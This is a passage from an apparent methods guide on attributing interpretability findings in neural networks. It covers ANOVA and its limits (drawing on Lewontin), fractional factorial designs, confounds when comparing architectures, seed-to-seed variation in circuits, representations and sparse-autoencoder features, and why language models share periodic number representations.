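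Suppose there are five seeds per cell, and runs in the same cell have a standard deviation of 6 points. MS_E is then 36, with 16 degrees of freedom. The sum of squares for data is 5 × 900 = 4,500, so F is 125. If data had no effect, F would exceed about 4.5 in 5% of such experiments.

F grows with the number of runs, so it doesn't measure how large an effect is. For that, researchers can use omega squared:

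ω² = (SS_effect − df_effect · MS_E) / (SS_T + MS_E)

ω² estimates the share of all variation, including variation between seeds, that the effect accounts for. The subtraction is necessary because random differences between runs would give even a factor with no effect a sum of squares above zero. In the example, ω² is 0.20 for data, 0.56 for architecture and 0.20 for the interaction. If the standard deviation within cells were 30 points instead of 6, the same averages would give F = 5 and ω² = 0.10 for data. An effect size from a study with noisy training runs is therefore not directly comparable to one from a study with stable runs.

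The F test also assumes that errors are independent and have the same variance in every cell, and both assumptions can fail for neural networks. Sengupta notes that runs sharing the same batches may have correlated errors, in which case the analysis should include the block as another term. The variances may differ if an LSTM cannot do the task, because its scores may all be close to chance whatever the seed, while the transformer's vary widely. The formulas also assume that the levels in the experiment are the only ones of interest. A claim about architectures in general needs random effects, which a later section covers.

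### Do the percentages say how much each cause contributed?

The shares of 58% for architecture and 21% for data depend on which networks are compared, so they don't measure how much of the finding is due to each cause. Suppose the researcher replaces the LSTM with a linear recurrent network, which also keeps a running summary but updates it by a simpler rule, and this network scores 78 on intact text and 22 on scrambled text. The sums of squares become 3,364 for data, 25 for architecture and 4 for the interaction, so data accounts for about 99% of the variation between cells. Scrambling still lowers the transformer's score by 60 points, but data's share of the variation has risen from 21% to 99% because the researcher compared the transformer with a different network.

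The shares also depend on the mix of architectures. If the researcher keeps the LSTM and adds two more architectures that behave exactly like the transformer, data accounts for 44% of the variation, architecture for 41% and the interaction for 15%.

The geneticist Richard Lewontin made the general argument in *The analysis of variance and the analysis of causes* (1974, reprinted in 2006). He was writing against people who inferred from the high heritability of IQ (the share of its variation associated with genetic differences) that changing the environment would do little. If two people each lay bricks for a wall, we can measure their contributions by counting the bricks, but if one mixes the mortar and the other lays the bricks, there is no sensible way to divide the wall between them. Genes and environments are like the second pair, and so are architectures and training data, since a network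 needs both to have any activations.

ANOVA avoids this problem by dividing up the variation in a population instead of the trait itself. Lewontin objected that this answers a different question. The result is local, because it depends on which genotypes and environments are present and how common each is. The apparent separation of the sources of variation is also misleading, because holding the environment constant can increase the total variation instead of just removing the environment's share.

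In the invented experiment, the variance between the four cells is 1,075, of which 225 is associated with data. If the researcher trains only on intact text, the two remaining scores are 85 and 5, which have a variance of 1,600. With only scrambled text, the scores are 25 and 5, and the variance is 100. Subtracting 225 from 1,075 gives 850, which is the average of these two variances but matches neither.

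Lewontin made an exception for additive effects, meaning those with no interaction. The difference between two genotypes is then the same in every environment, so it doesn't matter which environments are common. The comparison of the transformer with the linear recurrent network comes close to this. But Lewontin warned against inferring additivity from a small interaction in one study, since studies usually cover a narrow range of conditions. A researcher who had tested only those two architectures would have found almost no interaction and might have expected the LSTM to behave similarly.

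A small main effect can be just as misleading. Lu and Bourrat (2022), in *On the causal interpretation of heritability from a structural causal modeling perspective*, give a hypothetical example of two plant genotypes grown at three temperatures. The first reaches heights of 5, 10 and 15 units, and the second 27, 20 and 13. Temperature changes the height of each genotype by at least 10 units, but accounts for only about 1% of the variation because warmth helps one genotype and harms the other. Likewise, in an interpretability study, data could have a large effect in every architecture even if its main effect were near zero.

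### Effects at stated levels

Crossed experiments are still useful for finding causes. The philosopher Neven Sesardic replied to Lewontin that a local analysis is still a causal analysis. Oftedal (2005), in *Heritability and Genetic Causation*, finds this limited point convincing, because a local causal claim only requires that a difference in one factor makes a difference to the outcome in a particular context. Sesardic also argued that results should carry over to sufficiently similar conditions. Oftedal is more sceptical of this, since it is hard to know in advance which conditions are similar. For example, the LSTM and the linear recurrent network are both recurrent, but they respond to scrambling quite differently in the invented experiment.

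Northcott (2008), in *Can ANOVA Measure Causal Strength?*, proposes a better measure: the difference between the outcomes at two stated levels of the cause. This is the counterfactual comparison from the first section. In the invented experiment, the strength of intact text relative to scrambled text is 60 points in a transformer and 0 in an LSTM. Adding other networks to the study would not change either number.

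Which factor matters more therefore depends on the size of the changes being compared. Northcott gives the example of a farmer whose plants vary in height far more with fertilizer (sum of squares 5,400) than with breed (150). If the farmer must choose between a large improvement in fertilizer and a small one in breed, fertilizer adds more height, 7.5 units against 2.5. If the choice is between a small improvement in fertilizer and a complete switch to the best breed, breed adds more, 5 units against 3.

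Jerzy Neyman raised a similar point in 1935, according to Walwyn and colleagues. He objected that experimenters usually want the effect of a factor at a particular level of the others, which he called a simple effect. Main effects can differ greatly from simple effects when factors interact, and a small experiment may fail to detect the interaction. Yates answered that nobody had claimed the two effects were the same, and that only a factorial experiment can reveal an interaction. He also criticized experimenters who vary one factor and guess the best levels of the others.

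Both had a point. In the invented experiment, the main effect of data is 30 points, which matches neither the 60-point effect in the transformer nor the zero effect in the LSTM. But a researcher who had studied only transformers would not have known that the effect disappears in an LSTM. So when the interaction is substantial, it makes sense to report the table of cell averages and the simple effects, and to treat percentages of variation as a summary of the particular networks tested.

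Lewontin thought that scientists should study norms of reaction, which are tables of the outcome for each combination of genotype and environment. Nobody can measure them for complex human traits, because geneticists cannot raise the same human genotype in many environments. Researchers who work with neural networks can train the same architecture on as many datasets as their budget allows, and the table of cell averages is the norm of reaction.

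### Interactions depend on the scale

Whether there is an interaction can depend on how the researcher measures the outcome. Suppose one architecture scores 80 on intact text and 20 on scrambled text, while another scores 8 and 2. Scrambling lowers the first architecture's score by 60 points and the second's by 6, which is a large interaction. But both scores fall to a quarter of their value, so the interaction disappears if the researcher analyses the logarithms of the scores.

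*Illustrations of interactions needed when investigating sleep* discusses this problem for memory tests. The proportion of words people recall probably doesn't rise linearly with the strength of the underlying memory, so an interaction in the proportions may not reflect an interaction in memory. Likewise, a rise in probe accuracy from 50% to 60% need not mean the same improvement in a network's internal representation as a rise from 89% to 99%.

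Crossover interactions, in which the order reverses, are safer. If intact text gives the higher score in one architecture and the lower score in another, any transformation that preserves the order of the scores also preserves the reversal. Such transformations can create or remove only interactions without a reversal.

In the invented experiment, whether a change of scale can remove the interaction depends on the LSTM's true averages. If both are 5, they stay equal on any scale while the transformer's stay different, so the interaction remains. But if they are 5.1 and 1.5, their ratio is 3.4, the same as the transformer's 85 to 25, and there is no interaction on a logarithmic scale. With five seeds per cell and a standard deviation of 6 points, the difference between two cell averages has a standard error of almost 4 points, so the experiment could not distinguish these two possibilities.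 Researchers should therefore choose the scale before they see the results, and check whether an interaction remains on other reasonable scales, especially when some cells are near chance or near perfect.

### Training only some of the cells

If a full factorial is too large, researchers can train models for a carefully chosen subset of its cells, a design called a fractional factorial. Some effects then become "aliased", meaning the experiment measures only their combination. The table shows the result for a well-chosen half of the cells when every factor has two levels.

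| Factors | Cells in full design | Cells in half | Each main effect merges with | Each two-factor interaction merges with |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 3 | 8 | 4 | an interaction of two factors | a main effect |
| 4 | 16 | 8 | an interaction of three factors | another two-factor interaction |
| 5 | 32 | 16 | an interaction of four factors | an interaction of three factors |

The first row can mislead a researcher who wants to separate data, task and architecture. Suppose we add a training task to the invented experiment, either predicting the next word or filling in hidden words, and it makes no difference to the score. With only four cells, the researcher uses next-word prediction for the transformer on intact text and the LSTM on scrambled text, and hidden words for the other two. Each level of each factor still appears twice. The next-word cells score 85 and 5, an average of 45, and the hidden-word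 cells score 25 and 5, an average of 15. The researcher would report that the training task makes a difference of 30 points, when the difference actually comes from the interaction between architecture and data.

More seeds would not help, because they would only measure the merged effect more precisely. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* (2026) explains that running only a fraction of the combinations is usually justified by the assumption that interactions of many factors tend to be negligible. That is often reasonable for an interaction of four factors, but much harder to defend for the interaction between architecture and data, which may be what the study is about.

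Sengupta's experiment is a good example of a larger fraction. It tested five changes to a small transformer:

- a gate on the output of attention
- an optimizer called Muon, which is a different rule for updating the weights
- extra normalisation, which rescales the vectors between steps
- mixture-of-experts layers, in which each token uses only some of the feed-forward units
- a recurrent mechanism in place of most of the attention layers.

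Sengupta trained 16 of the 32 combinations with two seeds each and measured the models' prediction loss on new text, where lower is better. The same design would work for a probe score or the strength of an induction head.

The results for the gate show why it matters to test changes in combination. When Sengupta added only the gate to the original model, the loss fell by 0.019. Averaged over the 16 combinations, however, the gate raised the loss by 0.002, which is within the margin of error. Some other change probably makes the gate redundant, but this design cannot identify which one. For instance, the interaction between the gate and Muon cannot be distinguished from the joint interaction of the other three changes. Testing only a fraction of the possible combinations can also leave out the one people most want to see. The model with all five changes had the lowest loss of the 16, but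 Sengupta did not train a model with every change except the gate, so it is unclear whether removing the gate would help.

The repeated runs were still useful. With one seed per combination, the statistical model has as many terms as there are data points, so there is no data left to estimate the error. Sengupta first used a standard workaround that assumes most effects are zero and infers the noise from the spread of the effects. This gave a noise estimate about six times as large as the one from the repeated runs, and only three of the five changes stood out. With the second seed, the benefit of normalisation and several interactions also became clear.

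The fraction may not have saved anything. Sixteen combinations with two seeds take 32 runs, the same as the full design with one seed. *The precision of fractional factorial designs under randomization* notes that under standard assumptions the two designs are equally precise for the same number of runs. The full design would have separated all the merged effects, but with one seed per combination, Sengupta would have had to assume that the highest-order interactions were zero to estimate the noise. A fraction saves the most when researchers can't train every combination even once, or when setting up a new one takes a lot of work.

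Researchers can also run a fraction of the design first and complete it later. The statistics handbook from NIST, the US standards institute, describes how to run the other half of an eight-run design for four factors. This completes the full 16-run design, in which two-factor interactions that were confounded with each other in the first half can be estimated separately.

### When changing one factor changes others

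The formulas assume that moving a factor from one level to another changes nothing else. Changing the architecture almost always changes something else too, so a factor can be confounded even in a perfectly crossed table.

The number of parameters is one example. Sengupta's original model has about 51 million. The mixture-of-experts version uses about 52 million for any one token but contains 161 million in total, so its advantage could come from routing tokens or from its greater size. To test the gate, Sengupta made the feed-forward blocks narrower, which kept the number of active parameters roughly equal. The two models are then similar in size, but they differ in both the gate and the width of these blocks. Neither choice isolates the component completely. Researchers can report which quantity stayed the same, or train one version matched on total parameters and another matched on active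 parameters and see whether the finding differs.

Training settings cause similar problems. Muon and the standard optimizer work best at different learning rates, so using the same rate for both would have put one at a disadvantage. Sengupta used 0.016 for one and 0.002 for the other, and therefore describes the results as comparisons of complete training recipes.

Some architectures also force a change of tokenizer. A network designed to read single characters or bytes, for example, cannot use GPT-2's tokens. If two networks with different tokenizers train on the same number of tokens, they see different amounts of text. BabyLM, a competition for training language models on limited data, sets its limits in words for this reason. Its smallest English track allows a corpus of 10 million words and 100 million words of reading in total. Yang, Zhu and colleagues (2026), in *Data-Efficient Language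 Modeling*, point out that token counts can't replace these word counts. But two networks that read the same words may still process different numbers of tokens and take different numbers of training steps. Where possible, it is better to train both architectures with the same tokenizer, because otherwise the study's "architecture" factor includes the tokenizer.

Two architectures built with the same seed can start from different weights even in the parts they share, although researchers often assume that those weights match. The seed fixes a sequence of random numbers, and the program assigns them in the order it builds the network. If one architecture lacks a component, every part the program builds after that point can receive different numbers.

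In a BabyLM experiment carried out by an AI research system, Yang and colleagues tested whether part of the attention mechanism that handles word positions affects how much a model benefits from reading compact restatements of a text instead of exact repetitions. They trained models with and without this component on both kinds of data and estimated an interaction of −0.69 between architecture and data. They then found that 53 of the 140 weight tensors (blocks of weights) shared by the two architectures had started from different values, even though the seed was the same. When they copied the shared weights from one network to the other before training, the interaction became +0.07, with an uncertainty interval that included zero. The architecture without the component still performed worse overall.

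Different starting weights do not by themselves favour one architecture, so their influence should average out over many seeds. But an interaction is a difference between differences, so its estimate includes random variation from all four cells. With few runs, that variation can be mistaken for a real interaction. Copying the same starting weights into both architectures removes part of this variation when they share most of their components, but it helps little with a transformer and an LSTM, which share almost none.

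## How much does a finding change when only the random seed changes?

Any comparison between two separately trained networks also compares two seeds. If a transformer and an LSTM get different probe scores, architecture may be the reason, but two transformers trained with different seeds would also get different scores. The effect of every other factor is therefore measured against the variation between seeds.

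In the previous section's invented experiment, runs in the same cell had a standard deviation of 6 points, so two runs of one recipe would differ by 10 points or more about a quarter of the time. A researcher who trained one network with each architecture and found a 10-point gap would have little evidence that architecture mattered.

### What a seed changes

One seed usually sets both a model's starting weights and the order of its training data. *PolyPythias* (van der Wal, Lesci and colleagues, 2025) used seeds this way to train nine new versions of the Pythia language models at each of five sizes, from 14 million to 410 million parameters, which makes ten seeds per size with the original runs. The training software shuffles the documents before cutting them into sequences, so models with different seeds train on different sequences, not just the same ones in another order. A difference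 between two of these models could therefore come from either the starting weights or the data. For the 160-million size, the release also has three runs that change only the data seed and three that change only the starting weights, which researchers could use to separate the two effects.

In some studies, the language model stays fixed and the seed controls something else. In Mahale's analyses of GPT-2 small, it selects which prompts to sample. In work on sparse autoencoders, it usually sets the autoencoder's starting weights. So "stable across seeds" can mean that a finding holds across training runs of the model, samples of prompts, or training runs of the autoencoder.

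### What counts as the same mechanism?

To measure how much a mechanism varies between seeds, researchers first have to decide when two models have the same one. They can't match attention heads by number, because the numbering within a layer is arbitrary, as Trott explains in *Generalizability in LLM-ology, revisited*. If heads 1 and 2 in layer 4 track noun phrases in one model, there is no reason to expect the same two heads to do so after retraining. Layer numbers are meaningful, though, because each layer works on the output of the one before.

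Trott proposes five "axes of correspondence" along which mechanisms in two models could match. Induction heads are the best-studied example.

| Axis | Two models match if the components | Evidence for induction heads |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | do the same job, wherever they are | Present in models of various sizes |
| Developmental | appear at a similar point in training | Similar course of development |
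| Positional | are in the same layer, or at the same relative depth | Similar relative depth |
| Relational | connect to other components in the same way | Work together with a head that attends to the previous token |
| Configurational | correspond to similar regions or shapes in the space of weights or activations | Not yet studied, as far as Trott knows |

Trott regards function as the minimum standard, and probably the only strictly necessary one, but still considers the other axes useful. Learning that two circuits do the same job but form at different times is informative, especially if the timing can be linked to some other difference between the models. Agreement on several axes is also more convincing evidence that two circuits are the same. The axes matter for attribution too, because a factor can affect one and not another. For example, when Chen and colleagues deleted repetitive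 text from the training data, induction heads formed later but ended up about as strong.

### Comparing whole layers

Trott's axes apply to components that a researcher has already identified. Other methods compare everything in a layer at once, and the most widely used is centred kernel alignment (CKA), which Kornblith, Norouzi and colleagues proposed for this purpose in *Similarity of Neural Network Representations Revisited* (2019). Run the same n inputs through both networks. Let X be the table of activations in a layer of the first network, with one row per input and one column per neuron, and let Y be the same for the second network. Subtract the average from each column. Then

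CKA(X, Y) = ‖YᵀX‖² / (‖XᵀX‖ · ‖YᵀY‖)

where ‖·‖ is the square root of the sum of all squared entries.

CKA compares two networks using pairs of inputs. For each network, the dot products between the activations for every pair of n inputs form an n × n table of similarities. CKA is the cosine of the angle between the two tables, treated as vectors. It is 1 if the tables are proportional and 0 if they have nothing in common. The two networks' neurons don't need to correspond or be equal in number. Rotating all the activations, or multiplying them by a constant, leaves CKA unchanged.

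An older method, canonical correlation analysis (CCA), finds pairs of directions, one in each network, along which the activations are most strongly correlated. Unlike CKA, it doesn't give more weight to directions with more variance. Suppose the activations in each of two layers vary along two independent directions, one with ten times the variance of the other. CKA is 0.99 if the networks share only the strong direction and 0.01 if they share only the weak one, while the average canonical correlation is 0.5 in both cases. Neither measure is always the right one. A circuit may depend on a direction with little variance, and a difference in that direction between two seeds would barely lower CKA.

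Kornblith and colleagues compared these measures on ten image-recognition networks with the same architecture but different starting weights. For each layer, they looked for the most similar layer in another network and checked whether it was the corresponding one. CKA found the right layer 99.3% of the time, linear regression 45.4%, and one common version of CCA 1.4%. A researcher using only that version of CCA could have concluded that retraining produces unrelated layers. On transformers, all the measures did reasonably well.

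The test assumes that corresponding layers in networks trained from different seeds should be the most similar. This is plausible, but it is also part of what we want to find out. If we choose a measure because it finds similarity between these networks, its results are not neutral evidence that they are similar. Kornblith and colleagues themselves call measuring similarity an ill-defined problem, because it isn't clear which aspects of a representation should count.

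### Stricter and looser criteria

One-to-one matching is much stricter than CKA because each neuron in one network must match a single neuron in the other that is active on the same inputs. If one layer is a rotated copy of another, CKA is 1, but the matching can fail completely because each neuron in the copy is a mixture of several original neurons.

Attention heads are easier to match across seeds. *Quantifying LLM Attention-Head Stability* (2026) compares them by their attention scores, which measure how strongly each token attends to the others. These scores can be compared because the tokens are the same for every seed, even though the weights of separately trained models have no common coordinate system.

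At the other extreme, *Convergence and Divergence of Language Models under Different Random Seeds* (Fehlauer, Mahowald and Pimentel, 2025) ignores the internals and counts two models as similar if they assign similar probabilities to the next token. Its similarity score is the expected Kullback–Leibler divergence between two seeds, negated so that higher values mean more similarity. This divergence is a standard measure of how far apart two probability distributions are. Earlier studies correlated the models' predictions across seeds, which can miss differences in the probabilities. For example, two simple models that predict from word frequencies alone, one more confident than the other, can have a correlation near 1 although their probabilities differ.

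*Tracking Equivalent Mechanistic Interpretations Across Neural Networks* (Sun and Toneva, 2026) tries to test whether two networks implement the same algorithm without first working out what that algorithm is. It starts from the principle that two interpretations are equivalent if every model that implements one also implements the other. The test has four steps.

1. Find the components of each model that are not part of its circuit for the task, and alter them in various ways. The altered versions should still use the original mechanism.
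2. Take two versions of model A and one of model B. Check whether the first version of A is closer to the other version of A or to the version of B. Two models are close if a linear map can convert the activations of each into those of the other with little error.
3. Repeat this many times, with A and B also swapping roles. Let p be the share of comparisons in which the two versions of the same model are at least as close to each other.
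4. Compute the "congruity", 1 − |2p − 1|. If the models are indistinguishable, p is about one half and congruity is 1. If versions of the same model are always closer, congruity is 0.

To check the method, Sun and Toneva hand-coded six algorithms that decide whether a list of ten numbers contains each number from 1 to 10. Four sort the list and two count. Congruity was high between implementations of the same algorithm, averaged 0.43 among the sorting algorithms and fell to 0.01 between sorting and counting. On the IOI task, congruity averaged 0.13 between GPT-2 and Pythia models, compared with 0.73 and 0.92 within the two families. This agrees with earlier circuit studies, which found one circuit in the GPT-2 models and another in the Pythia models.

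The same test could compare two seeds of the same training recipe, but it has weaknesses. GPT-2 and Pythia also differ in their training data, which may make their activations differ for reasons unrelated to IOI. The first step requires knowing which components are outside the circuit, and circuit discovery often finds different circuits when the analysis changes.

### Attention to the previous token

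Trott tested the developmental and positional axes on a very simple mechanism, attention heads that attend to the token immediately before the current one. The models were the nine new seeds at each of four Pythia sizes (14, 70, 160 and 410 million parameters), each at 16 checkpoints, which are copies saved during training. For a head h and a sentence of n tokens, the score is the average attention from each token to its predecessor:

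R_h = (1 / (n − 1)) · Σ A_h(i, i − 1), summed over i = 2, …, n

Here A_h(i, j) is the attention that head h gives to token j when processing token i. Trott computed this score on sentences from ten English stories and followed the highest-scoring head in each model.

In all 36 models, strong attention to the previous token emerged around training step 1,000, after about 2 billion tokens. A single smooth curve with training step as its only input fit the data from all models and checkpoints with an R² of 0.95. The correlation between two models' trajectories averaged 0.99 for models of the same size with different seeds, and 0.95 for models of different sizes. In larger models, the attention systematically appeared earlier, rose faster and reached a higher peak.

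These figures may somewhat overstate how alike the seeds are. Every trajectory starts low and rises steeply, which is enough to produce a high correlation even if the trajectories differ in overall height. The checkpoints are also sparse around the rise, with one at step 512 and the next at step 1,000, so small differences in timing could go unnoticed. Still, the heads did not form ten times later in any seed, a difference the experiment would have revealed.

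Position varied much more. In the 14-million-parameter model, which has six layers, the strongest heads formed in layer 3 for some seeds and in layer 4 for others. Across model sizes, the strongest heads showed only some tendency to form in the middle layers. The conclusions about position also changed when Trott divided attention to the previous token by each token's attention to itself, while the conclusions about timing stayed the same.

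Trott measured only where the heads attend. Without ablations, the experiment can't show that they have the same function in every seed.

### Ambiguous words

Rivière and Trott (2025), in *Start Making Sense(s)*, found the same combination of regular timing and variable position in a more complex ability. They studied how Pythia models work out the meaning of an ambiguous word, such as "lamb" in "marinated lamb" and "friendly lamb". They measured the distance between a model's activation vectors for the word in two sentences, and tested how well it predicted people's judgments of how related the two meanings are. This distance explained 15% of the variation in the judgments for the smallest model and 52% for the 410-million-parameter model.

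In the original 14-million-parameter model, two heads in layer 3 attended strongly to the word that settles the meaning. Ablating them reduced performance clearly more than ablating other heads from the same layer, so they have a causal role in this model.

Rivière and Trott then looked at performance and attention in the nine other seeds. Final performance varied somewhat, but performance changed sharply at similar checkpoints in every seed, and attention to the key word rose most between steps 1,000 and 2,000. The head that attended to that word most was in layer 3 in roughly half the seeds and in layer 4 in the rest. A researcher who ablated the same layer-3 heads in another seed would often have removed the wrong ones and might have concluded that the model resolves ambiguity without such heads.

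The two studies are not independent evidence that position varies, because both used the same 14-million-parameter models. In the ambiguity sentences, the key word always comes directly before the ambiguous one, so a head that simply attends to the previous token would look like one that resolves ambiguity. When Rivière and Trott separated the two words, as in "friendly sort of lamb", one of the two layer-3 heads switched its attention to "of". The split between layers 3 and 4 is probably in large part one phenomenon that both studies measured.

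The cause of the split is also unclear. Van der Wal and colleagues, who trained the models, report that both the starting weights and the training batches differed between seeds. Rivière and Trott say the sequence of batches was identical, which would leave the starting weights as the only explanation.

Variation across seeds provides a baseline for judging differences between architectures. If one small architecture had its key head in layer 3 and another had it in layer 4, that would not be evidence of an effect of architecture, because changing only the seed can produce the same difference. If the head formed at step 1,000 in one and step 20,000 in the other, seed variation would be a much less likely explanation.

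### Fifty training runs

Van der Wal and colleagues found that models of the same size had similar accuracy on multiple-choice tests across seeds. They also trained probes for seven kinds of linguistic information, including parts of speech, grammatical relations and sentiment. The probes' results changed in similar ways during training for all seeds, so by this measure the models learned the same things at about the same time.

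The models' individual answers agreed less. Van der Wal and colleagues measured agreement with Cohen's kappa, which is 0 for chance and 1 for perfect agreement. Agreement between seeds peaked at about 0.7 around step 1,000, apparently because all the models at first gave the same wrong answers. It then fell to about 0.5 and stayed there. Two models with equal accuracy can therefore get different questions right, so a finding about how one model answers a particular question may not hold for a model trained with another seed.

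Two of the fifty runs, seeds 3 and 4 of the 410-million-parameter model, were outliers. Their training loss spiked, and their accuracy dropped more than two standard deviations below the average for that size. Van der Wal and colleagues summarised the weights at each checkpoint with statistics such as their average size and variance, then fitted a model that sorts the checkpoints into five phases. Normal runs went through the phases in order. The two outliers left one phase too early, skipped the next and later fell back to an earlier one. The deviation began long before the test scores dropped, but it was hard to use as a warning because predicting final performance reliably took at least 120,000 of the 143,000 training steps.

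For interpretability, such runs are a reason to report every seed separately as well as the average. Someone who studied one 410-million run chosen at random would have a one in five chance of picking an outlier. Someone who studied three would miss both outliers almost half the time, and would then underestimate how much seeds can matter. (A later section discusses how many seeds a claim needs and how to estimate uncertainty by resampling them.)

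### Individual neurons

Results look far less stable at the level of single neurons. In *Universal Neurons in GPT2 Language Models*, Gurnee, Horsley and colleagues (2024) recorded the activations of every neuron in five GPT-2 models with different seeds over 100 million tokens, and computed the correlation for every pair of neurons from different models. Only 1–5% of neurons were "universal", meaning they consistently had a counterpart active on the same inputs. Most of these had a clear interpretation and fell into a few families.

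*Universal Neurons in GPT-2* (2025) followed such neurons through the training of five GPT-2 models. The neurons appeared early and became more common, particularly in deeper layers, and over 80% were still universal at the next stage examined. Ablating them raised the models' loss significantly, so they contribute to the models' predictions.

Two GPT-2 models can hold the same information in different combinations of neurons, which one-to-one matching would miss, so the result doesn't show that at least 95% of what a model computes depends on the seed. But it does limit claims about single neurons. If a neuron found in one model is missing from another with different training data, it would most likely have been missing after a change of seed too.

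### Features from sparse autoencoders

Researchers often use sparse autoencoders to avoid relying on individual neurons, but the features these produce also depend on the random seed. Paulo and Belrose (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders Trained on the Same Data Learn Different Features*, trained autoencoders with about 131,000 features on one part of Meta's Llama 3 8B language model and found that only 30% of the features were shared across seeds. They concluded that a set of features found this way is a useful way to break down activations rather than a complete list of the features the model "truly" uses.

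The same technique can look robust under a different criterion. *Identifying Functionally Important Features with End-to-End Sparse Dictionary Learning* (2024) describes its training runs as robust to the seed, based on two seeds that also changed the data samples. This robustness is about how well training worked overall, and two autoencoders can reconstruct the activations equally well with different features.

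The most detailed study is *Unstable Features, Reproducible Subspaces* by Gerasimov, Rusalev and colleagues (2026). They trained 96 autoencoders with 16,384 features each on the same layer of GPT-2, using the same data in the same order and changing only the autoencoder's starting weights. They counted a feature as reappearing in another run if that run had a feature with a similar direction in activation space, meaning a cosine similarity of at least 0.7. The average feature reappeared in about 75% of the other runs. About 52% of features were stable, reappearing in at least 95% of runs, and 10% were unstable, reappearing in at most 5%.

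These percentages depend on the cosine threshold and the type of autoencoder. A stricter threshold lowers the stable share. Paulo and Belrose had also found that the type of autoencoder matters. The main experiment used the TopK type, which keeps only the 64 most active features for each token. An older type, which penalises activity instead, had almost no unstable features and 81% stable ones, but it captured only 83% of the variation in the activations, compared with 89% for TopK. Longer training didn't eliminate the unstable features, whose share levelled off at about 8%.

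Removing the stable features damaged the reconstruction and GPT-2's predictions much more than removing four times as many unstable features, which are active less often. Unstable features tended to respond to surface details such as word fragments, capital letters and punctuation.

Gerasimov and colleagues found, however, that the unstable features together span similar regions of activation space in every run, so they are not just noise. If the real structure is a flat plane, one autoencoder may describe it with one set of directions and another with a different set, so no single direction reappears although the plane does. They tested this explanation on artificial data with 80 independent features and 20 that shared a plane. The independent features reappeared almost every time, but the others did so only about a quarter of the time. This shows that the explanation can work, although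 they don't claim that it covers every unstable feature in real models.

Stability also helps catch the false positives that Heap and colleagues found in random models. When Gerasimov and colleagues repeated their procedure on a GPT-2 with random weights, many features still received high interpretability scores, but the share of stable features fell sharply.

All three autoencoder studies kept the language model fixed, so they measure how reliable the autoencoders are. A researcher who trains one autoencoder on each of two models and finds different features can't tell whether the models differ or only the autoencoders do. Training several autoencoders on each model gives a baseline for how much features vary when the model stays the same. The comparison between models has to rely on which inputs activate each feature, because directions in two separately trained models are not directly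 comparable.

### Models without released seeds

Most developers release only one run of each model, so outside researchers can't check whether a finding holds under a different seed. Trott concedes that this makes generalizability hard to study, and adds that the available models aren't a representative sample of possible models because they reflect research and commercial interests. But Trott argues that the question is still important. Researchers can use open models such as Pythia and OLMo 2, and a single study need not cover all five axes. A study of position, for instance, needs several seeds but no checkpoints from the middle of training.

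Another objection is that automated methods will soon find the circuits in any new model, so researchers won't need to generalize from older models. Trott answers that they would still need a way to describe how those circuits are similar and how they differ.

Van der Wal and colleagues list a few other collections, including 25 versions of BERT and ten of GPT-2 in two sizes. All of these models are small by current standards. Another group trained ten seeds of a Llama 2 model with 7 billion parameters, but has not released the intermediate checkpoints. Researchers therefore mostly have to assume that seeds matter about as much in larger models as in small ones.

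## Why do different language models represent numbers in similar ways?

Language models with very different designs represent numbers with the same repeating pattern, in which numbers that are 2, 5 or 10 apart share part of their representation. The universality hypothesis predicts this kind of similarity. In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) looked for its cause by varying the training data, architecture, optimizer and tokenizer. They found that the similarity consists of two properties with different causes, and that one is much more common than the other.

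### Periodic features in pretrained models

A language model represents each input token with a learned vector called an embedding. Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, examined GPT-2 XL's embeddings of the numbers 0 to 520, taken in order. They used a Fourier transform, which splits a sequence into waves of different periods. Among the short waves, those with periods 2, 2.5, 5 and 10 stood out. A wave of period 2 separates even numbers from odd ones, and a wave of period 10 helps identify the last digit. Several other pretrained models had similar waves.

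GPT-2 XL also uses these waves. After extra training on sums of two numbers up to 260, it added correctly 99.7% of the time. When Zhou and colleagues removed the short waves from the outputs of both the attention layers and the feed-forward blocks, accuracy fell to 27%. When they instead removed only the long waves from the feed-forward blocks, it fell to 36%. The long waves give the rough size of the answer, and the short ones pick out the exact number.

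To find out where the waves come from, Zhou and colleagues trained the same network on addition alone, starting from random weights. It didn't develop the waves and reached 94.4% accuracy, and its errors were often off by one. GPT-2 small, a much smaller model, reached only 54% when trained this way. But when they gave it pretrained embeddings and kept those fixed, it reached 100% with each of five seeds. They concluded that pretraining is crucial for the mechanism.

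That is good evidence that the embeddings matter, but it doesn't show what causes the waves. Pretraining on text differs from training on addition in both data and task, and many properties of text could be responsible. Comparing more released models doesn't help much either. *Language Models Learn Universal Representations of Numbers* (2025) reports that probes based on sine waves could read numbers from the activations of six models from three families, but all six were trained on human text.

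### The clock and the pizza

Other work suggested that architecture can change how a network handles numbers. In *The Clock and the Pizza*, Zhong, Liu and colleagues (2023) trained small networks on modular addition, in which numbers wrap around as hours do on a 12-hour clock, where 10 + 3 = 1. They used 59 numbers instead of 12. Many networks place the numbers on a circle, with number a at angle wa, and Zhong and colleagues described two ways of adding numbers placed like this.

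- The clock algorithm adds the two angles and reads off the number at the resulting angle. This requires multiplication, because cos(x + y) = cos x · cos y − sin x · sin y. Attention can multiply, since the weights it computes from the input multiply other values.
- The pizza algorithm takes the midpoint between the two points on the circle. All pairs with the same sum have midpoints on one line through the centre, so the network only has to work out which line, or "slice", the midpoint is on. This needs only addition and absolute values, which feed-forward blocks can handle.

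The pizza algorithm works poorly when two numbers are on nearly opposite sides of the circle. Their midpoint lies at a distance of |cos(w(a − b)/2)| from the centre, so in these cases it is close to the centre and the slice is hard to identify. Networks compensate by using several circles with different spacings. In one pizza network, a single circle gave 33% accuracy and three gave 91%.

Zhong and colleagues varied the "attention rate", which runs from 0, where attention gives every token the same weight, to 1 for normal attention. Networks with a low rate tended towards the pizza algorithm and those with a high rate towards the clock. The switch came at a higher attention rate in wider networks, so the effect of attention depended on width. The task and training data were the same throughout, so this is fairly direct evidence that architecture affects which algorithm a network learns. However,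 the result covers only a minority of the networks, because just 34% of those with one layer and between 6% and 12% of those with two to four layers arranged their numbers in circles.

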